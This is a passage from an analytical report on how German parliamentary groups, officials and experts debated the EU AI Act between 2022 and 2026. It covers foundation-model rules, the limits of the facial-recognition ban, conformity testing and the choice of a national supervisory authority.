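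The AfD's demand for a short transition works against its other demands. The party wanted the Act to take effect within a year at most, because the technology was moving so fast, and to use that year for further consultation and amendments. A small firm would have had half as long to prepare as the final Act allowed for most rules, and the rules could still have changed during that time. On 15 November, Barbara Benkstein (named Lenk in the motion) asked the government whether it would push for a shorter transition, and then how it could make the Act friendlier to business.

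In the October plenary debate, she warned that an "overcomplicated legal framework" would in the end help only China and the United States. The AfD's objection to a new supervisory authority comes from her November committee remarks against Die Linke's motion. None of the 18 demands in her group's text mentions such an authority.

In December 2023 she returned to open source, saying that many people saw it as a real counterweight to the monopolies that dominant corporations threatened to form, and asked where the government stood. Brantner replied that the Act contained a significant exemption for open source and that the government viewed it critically. The AfD later tabled a separate motion on open-source AI, on which the committee reported in May 2024. According to the Bundestag's report, the group argued that global technology companies were driving most large language model development,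 helped by their capital, data and computing power.

### Debates and votes on the two motions

The plenary was due to debate both motions on 7 July 2023, three days after the groups tabled them, but the item was dropped from the agenda (Bundestag, *Abgesetzt*, 2023). The first debate took place in October, and by the time the committee voted on the CDU/CSU motion, the trilogue was less than a month from ending.

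In the October debate, Tabea Rößner (Greens) called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" and said common standards gave companies equal conditions. Funke-Kaiser and Benkstein both attacked the CDU/CSU's record in government before 2021. Funke-Kaiser said the AI strategies it had helped write did not even mention generative AI, and Benkstein asked why it had not carried out its ideas when it had the chance. Mordhorst repeated the charge in committee. This may have been fair criticism of the party, but it did not address the merits of the 23 demands.

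On 15 November the committee discussed the motion together with a government report on the AI Safety Summit in Britain, so several members spent most of their three minutes on the summit. Their reasons for their votes were short and of uneven quality.

Zorn said for the record that the SPD would reject the motion because it did not go far enough. He did not say in what respect, and this objection is hard to reconcile with a motion that mostly asked for fewer duties. His other reason was that the SPD was trying to influence the trilogue through the government.

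Rößner mainly objected that the CDU/CSU wanted uniform enforcement but no EU authority to ensure it. This slightly overstates the motion, which opposed large authorities in Brussels but did not rule out a small one. Still, she identified a real gap, because the group never said who would make 27 national regulators interpret the law the same way. She also complained that the motion ignored biometric mass surveillance and sustainability. It did ignore surveillance, but it mentioned sustainability as something to cut back.

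Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke described that part more accurately when she objected that the CDU/CSU wanted to lower the requirements on sustainability, climate protection and risk assessment and to weaken data protection and fundamental rights. She gave the example of software that places job advertisements, where she said people had already found risks of discrimination in practice. The CDU/CSU's argument about skilled workers did not resolve this problem, because an advertisement does nothing to relieve a labour shortage if it never reaches a qualified woman or an older applicant.

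The AfD abstained. Benkstein agreed that Brussels needed no more bureaucracy and that the environmental criterion could go, but she found many of the demands too abstract to judge their effects. This is an odd complaint about a motion that cites articles and paragraphs, and her own group's text includes demands as general as avoiding over-regulation "hostile to innovation". The two motions differed on points that would have explained an abstention better:

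| Subject | CDU/CSU motion | AfD motion |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | No demand | General ban for surveillance purposes |
| Copyright and large models | Remove the duties from the Act | Make providers disclose the protected data they trained on |
| Personal data for AI development | Easier use | No demand |
| Time before the Act takes effect | No demand | One year at most |
| Autonomous weapons | No demand | International ban |

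According to the Bundestag's report on the CDU/CSU motion, the economics, research and EU affairs committees, which advised on it, also recommended rejection that same day, with the same split as the digital committee. The identical result in four committees suggests that the groups had settled their positions beforehand and that nothing said in the digital committee changed a vote.

The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023) contains the full agenda for 13 December, and the AfD's own motion was still missing from it. By then the trilogue had ended, so a statement on how Germany should negotiate in it no longer had a purpose. The other groups' replies to the AfD in the committee's AI debates of late 2023 therefore give little indication of which of its 18 demands they might have shared.

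### From the trilogue deal to German approval

Wissing had reservations about the trilogue deal of December 2023. He told the committee that AI needed regulation but that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market, and that he would judge the result only once he had the written text. Benkstein reminded the government that Wissing had earlier called a possible failure of the Act less dramatic, since what mattered was getting it right. Brantner agreed with Wissing that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept something bad, but her own first verdict on the deal was positive.

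Brandl found Wissing's position "very likeable" and said he would agree with it, but saw no sign that it had shaped the negotiations. Wissing rejected this and said the government had spoken with one voice. Brandl's colleague Thomas Jarzombek called the deal the "worst of both worlds", saying it allowed an infrastructure for biometric identification while burdening foundation models with bureaucracy. He also asked whether Germany would apply only the minimum or use its freedom to add stricter rules. Mordhorst was pleased because he had never heard the CDU/CSU speak so clearly against biometric surveillance. However, this was one member's remark, and the group's motion five months earlier had not mentioned biometric surveillance.

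In January 2024 the FDP-led ministries held up Germany's approval of the Act before giving way, and the member states voted on it on 2 February. Officials' statements from December suggest why the FDP could accept the text. According to Brantner, the deal excluded research and development from the Act, provided for test environments and let codes of practice set out the duties for less powerful models, all of which Germany had wanted. There was also little time to negotiate a better deal. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the FDP-led justice ministry expected the European Parliament's last pre-election plenary session to be in early April, after which the Act would have had to wait for the next Parliament. A German refusal would have risked that delay, and the FDP would have had to defend that refusal to two coalition partners who wanted the law.

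The February 2025 election returned the CDU/CSU to government, with the SPD, and left the FDP without seats. In June 2026 the new coalition passed Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act against the votes of the AfD, Greens and Die Linke, as heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports. Earlier that month, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2026), the CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD had recommended rejecting a motion from Die Linke opposing any EU move to loosen the Act or add exemptions for AI to the GDPR. The CDU/CSU's vote was consistent with its demands in opposition, which included easier use of personal data, while the SPD again voted with its coalition partner.

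## Three disputes: large models, facial recognition and supervision

Die Linke was the only group in the committee that wanted to classify foundation models as high-risk. On facial recognition, an SPD member pressed officials of his own government on questions Die Linke had raised. On supervision, members of four groups were looking for a way to spare companies and citizens from dealing with a confusing number of authorities.

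### Should foundation models count as high-risk?

Petra Sitte repeated Die Linke's demand on 8 November 2023. Under that demand and her group's call for public checks on every high-risk system, the state would have had to inspect a model such as the one behind ChatGPT before its release in Europe.

According to the Bundestag's record, Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) replied that this made no sense within the Act's overall logic, because one has to judge the specific uses people build on a model. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP) predicted, without offering evidence, that Europe would no longer be able to develop foundation models and that the work would move elsewhere. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI had reminded the committee in 2022 that the Act permits high-risk AI and merely sets higher standards for it. Kemmer's objection is stronger because the same model can draft a birthday poem or sort job applicants.

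Even if the law regulates only uses of AI, however, developers may end up with much of the paperwork. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot see what data the developer used to train it, so it has to ask. According to the Bundestag's transcript of the September 2022 hearing, Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said special rules for start-ups helped his firm only to a limited extent, because the full regulation applied to its customers and partners, who passed its requirements on to the firm.

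Sitte asked the government when legal responsibility for a system like ChatGPT passes from the provider to the user, a question that anyone who wants to regulate how such systems are used needs to answer. Anna Christmann of the economics ministry did not answer it in her closing remarks.

Tabea Rößner (Greens) took a middle position. She endorsed her party's proposals in the European Parliament for a risk-based approach like that of the Digital Services Act, which gives the largest online platforms extra duties. For AI, some duties would apply to every large model and more to those that could do the most damage. She did not say how to decide which models would have the extra duties. Neither the SPD nor the AfD addressed the high-risk label that day.

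### The German position with France and Italy

A week later, Reinhard Brandl (CDU/CSU) said he had read in the press that Germany had joined France in resisting stricter rules for foundation models, and asked what the government wanted instead. According to the Bundestag's record of 15 November, Christmann answered that the government wanted to separate the development of models from their application. Developers would have to be transparent and provide some basic general information, while the core of the AI Act would deal with applications. She said there was agreement on having transparency rules, and that the European Parliament had made proposals in that direction too.

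A joint paper by Germany, France and Italy became public within days. The three governments proposed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a standard description of each model, and there would be no penalties at first. This was lighter regulation than the Parliament wanted and much lighter than Die Linke wanted. It also left open what would happen if a developer published a poor description before penalties were introduced.

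Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had accused Germany, France and other member states of trying to torpedo the negotiations on general-purpose AI to protect national champions. Joana Cotar, who sat in the committee without a parliamentary group, named Aleph Alpha as the German example and asked whether there was any truth to the accusation. The question was pointed because Bengio was due to chair the international expert panel announced at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the German government had just nominated a member to it.

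Christmann replied that Germany was pushing the negotiations forward and wanted to finish them quickly. She said it wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, and that this was its position "and no other". Her reply answers the charge of sabotage but hardly that of favouritism, because in practice such conditions would benefit the handful of European firms developing large models, including Aleph Alpha.

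Still, the government's principle did not depend on those firms' interests. Jürgen Geuter, who was sceptical of the industry's promises, had told the committee a year earlier that risk becomes visible only in the finished application. The government may have believed this argument and also welcomed the benefit to those firms. Cotar followed up by asking whether Germany had discussed the matter with Bengio at the summit. Daniela Brönstrup of the economics ministry confirmed that she had spoken with him one to one but did not say what about.

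The final Act did not classify all large models as high-risk. Its graded duties are closest to what Rößner had outlined, although it also included the codes of practice that Germany had wanted.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, thought even this went too far. According to the Bundestag's transcript of the May 2024 hearing, he told Barbara Benkstein (AfD) that volunteers who write open-source models cannot afford to meet such requirements, so the Act would prevent their work. In 2022 he had warned that students who uploaded a simple statistical model as an exercise could become liable for whatever a stranger did with it. Given the Act's exemption for open source, his warning matters most for the largest models, which few volunteers can afford to train.

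### Where does "real-time" end?

The governing parties had seemed to settle the question of facial recognition in their 2021 coalition agreement. At the 2022 hearing, Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) read out the agreement's sentence that European law must rule out AI-based biometric recognition in public spaces. That sentence does not distinguish between live images and recordings, but the draft Act banned only real-time remote identification for law enforcement, with exceptions. Domscheit-Berg asked whether she would be protected if someone sitting opposite her on the underground scanned her face.

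Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch doubted that the ban was broad enough. She asked why identifying demonstrators afterwards from video should be any less of a problem for their fundamental rights. She pointed out that people cannot tell when a system is running, so the cameras may keep them away from a protest even when the system is off.

By 8 November 2023, the government wanted an EU-wide ban on real-time identification in public. Christmann said it took a more nuanced view of retrospective identification, which the ministries were still discussing. The aim was to balance necessary bans against the need to analyse evidence. Kemmer, whose group had said little about facial recognition, defended some uses of emotion recognition, a related technology, that day. She cited a project in southern Germany that used it with autistic children, and argued that such a use belonged in a different category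 from use by security authorities.

On 15 November, Domscheit-Berg asked whether identification became "retrospective" half a minute later, half an hour later or the next day. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry answered that it is no longer real-time once the recording process is complete. When she objected that the process was complete a second later, he replied that a recording does not end with each individual image. He saw the main difference in what the state was doing, since real-time systems identify huge numbers of people, while retrospective identification is an investigative measure aimed at a particular person in a single case.

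Armand Zorn (SPD) had prepared different questions, but said the exchange had made him suspicious and asked how the law could draw a clear line. Christmann said the government wanted to prevent mass surveillance without cause, and that analysing recordings would require a specific reason, such as a particular prosecution. Zorn found this helpful and asked whether there would also be a technical distinction and a judge's order.

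Büttner talked instead about the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles. He said they would make clear that a system was still real-time even if it treated each image as a finished recording. He admitted that the term was not ideal. Zorn told him he had not answered the question, and Christmann then repeated that the government wanted a clear distinction.

In the second round, Domscheit-Berg said she feared that cameras would record every demonstration and market square, that the authorities would keep the footage, and that a police officer somewhere in Europe would check it against a database of offenders the next day. Büttner now also answered Zorn's question about judges, so Domscheit-Berg's example can be compared with all three of the officials' criteria.

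| Officials' criterion | Domscheit-Berg's example |
|---|---|
| The recording is complete | Met by the next day |
| The police have a specific reason | Arguably met, because they are looking for particular offenders |
| A judge has approved the search | Left to national law; in Germany, required depending on how serious the intrusion is |

None of the criteria reliably rules out Domscheit-Berg's example. The second is the most important, and it fails because Büttner was thinking only of the person the police want to find, while she was thinking of everyone whose face the software has to compare. As she pointed out, live systems also usually search for people on a list, so the contrast between identifying a crowd and identifying a suspect was weaker than he suggested.

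Büttner conceded that the Act could not completely prevent her scenario. He said that it did not regulate video surveillance and that the courts would have to deal with attempts to get round the ban. He said the goal was to exclude live identification, which was "hard enough".

The officials also had a reasonable case in mind. If a camera has filmed an assault, most people would want the police to be able to identify the attacker. Domscheit-Berg did not say whether she would allow the police to use software for this. But the coalition agreement, as she had quoted it, made no exception for such cases. The government had narrowed its own promise, and its officials defended the narrower version without explaining how it was consistent with the agreement.

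The final Act's definition of real-time identification includes "limited short delays", so the police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few seconds, although the Act does not specify how long such a delay may be. Identification from recordings counts as high-risk. Police who use it to search for a suspect must request approval from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime.

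European law therefore includes a weaker version of the judge's order Zorn had called for, although Büttner had said such an order was a matter for national rules. The Act also forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Lawyers could still argue over whether searching a whole day's footage for everyone in an offender database is untargeted. These duties are part of the high-risk rules, which now start only in December 2027.

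At the May 2024 hearing, Kilian Groß of the European Commission explained that Germany and other member states may pass stricter rules on retrospective identification. They also decide whether to allow any exceptions to the real-time ban. Domscheit-Berg asked whether the coalition had to use this freedom to keep its promise.

Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch saw no logical reason to treat the two forms differently. If anything, he thought recordings created additional dangers, because they allow the police to build profiles of people's behaviour and give authorities a reason to store footage for longer. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv wanted Germany to extend the Act's ban on remote identification in public, which covers state bodies, to companies. The committee had hardly discussed private operators. The coalition collapsed six months later without passing an implementing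 law.

### Who should test high-risk systems?

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would carry out the conformity assessment themselves. At the 2022 hearing, Parsa Marvi (SPD) said this was almost like testing his own car at the TÜV, the German inspection association. He put the question to Joachim Bühler, who ran the TÜV's federation. Bühler agreed, comparing it to letting his children mark their own dictations. He argued that testing a product takes different skills from developing it, but did not accuse companies of bad intentions.

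Bühler also described gaps in the draft. Among stand-alone systems, only facial recognition would need an outside test. AI inside a product would need one only if the product already did. An inspector would therefore check the AI in a lift but not the AI in a toy, even if the AI was what made the toy dangerous. His example was Cayla, a talking doll with speech recognition. Bühler's members sell inspections, but Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB, who had less to gain from outside testing, also asked why anyone would create a high-risk category and then leave the checking to the providers.

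Glauner argued against outside tests at the same hearing. He expected the Act to become a source of income for testers, and said small and medium-sized companies would struggle to pay them. However, he said these companies would also struggle to pay for internal testing and documentation. His argument was against the duties themselves, and it gives little reason to prefer self-assessment once those duties exist. He preferred to tighten the existing rules for each sector, such as cars or medical devices.

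Marvi's comparison also has a weakness, because car inspectors work from detailed standards and nobody had yet written these for most AI systems. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association told the May 2024 hearing that the standards had to be ready by the summer or autumn of 2025 to give companies enough time. He said conformity assessment was companies' biggest worry about the Act because they could do it in-house but had no experience of it. Missing standards are also a problem for outside testers, but outside testers aren't selling the product they assess.

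Marvi had also asked about updates. Bühler replied that Tesla could change a car's ground clearance by five centimetres through a software update without a new inspection. He said an AI system may change fundamentally after approval, so regulators need a way to retest it when safety is at stake. Neither he nor Marvi said how large a change should trigger a new test.

The government did not share Marvi's doubts. In November 2023, Domscheit-Berg asked whether it still opposed mandatory outside testing after signing the British summit's declaration on AI risks. Christmann said it did, because self-assessment was the basic principle of the Act and she saw no need to change it. The declaration dealt mainly with the most advanced models, so it did not strictly commit the government to outside tests of recruitment software. But Christmann gave no reason beyond the principle.

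The final Act kept self-assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, told the 2024 hearing that an outside body would hardly ever have to carry out the assessment. Germany cannot require more outside assessments on its own because, as Groß explained, member states may restrict how people use AI but may not add requirements for putting a product on the market, since that would break up the single market. Most of the outside checking therefore falls to the authorities that supervise systems already on sale.

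### One supervisor or many?

In November 2023, Christmann wanted each sector's existing authorities to supervise AI in that sector. To avoid bottlenecks, she also wanted to separate approving the bodies that test AI systems from market surveillance. Germany would create new authorities only if the need became clear.

By the May 2024 hearing, this had become the main subject. Marvi called centralisation one of the big questions for the SPD. He said the existing federal and sector structures had worked well, but that companies and consumers wanted a single point of contact. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, advised him to centralise complaints and contact with Brussels, but to leave banks to the financial regulator BaFin and medical devices to their own regulator. She declined to choose between the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy, and the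 data protection authorities, but warned that a new authority would take longer to build than the twelve months available.

Kemmer complained that the supervisory structure made even people who had worked on the subject for years dizzy, at a time when everyone was talking about cutting bureaucracy. She asked Kilian about the advantages of the Network Agency. He said Germany should learn from data protection. Founders had told him that the data protection authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were much more demanding than those in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. This was hearsay from companies, but it matched the CDU/CSU's long-standing complaint about uneven enforcement. Kilian would give the agency both of Christmann's tasks, in separate departments.

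Rößner asked Ehrig which authority she preferred and what an advisory council on AI would do. Ehrig leaned towards the Network Agency because it already coordinated other regulators under the Digital Services Act. The council would contribute knowledge from civil society, research and business, and would have a right to information from the supervisor. Groß was non-committal because such bodies already existed at EU level.

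Funke-Kaiser was more interested in the supervisor as an adviser to small companies. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association told him that different teams should handle advice and inspection, because a founder will not speak openly about a system's problems to someone whose job is to find fault with it. Benkstein used her time to ask about reviewing the Act, open source and education, so the hearing does not show which supervisor the AfD preferred.

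The most serious obstacle was constitutional. Roth-Isigkeit said Germany could set up a central federal authority or leave supervision to the states (Länder), but could not have a federal AI centre working jointly with the states' sector authorities, because the constitution does not allow this kind of mixed administration. If he was right, Kilian's idea of a federal task force to keep the states' supervisors in line would face serious constitutional problems, and Fetic's plan for a central coordinator would need careful design. Roth-Isigkeit saw hardly any alternative to centralising supervision at federal level, with the states giving advice and running test environments.

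The next government largely followed that advice. Its implementing bill (21/4594) gave the Federal Network Agency the central role in AI supervision, while BaFin and other specialised regulators remained responsible for their own fields. The Bundestag passed the bill in June 2026. The Greens and Die Linke, which had wanted strong supervision from the start, voted against it.
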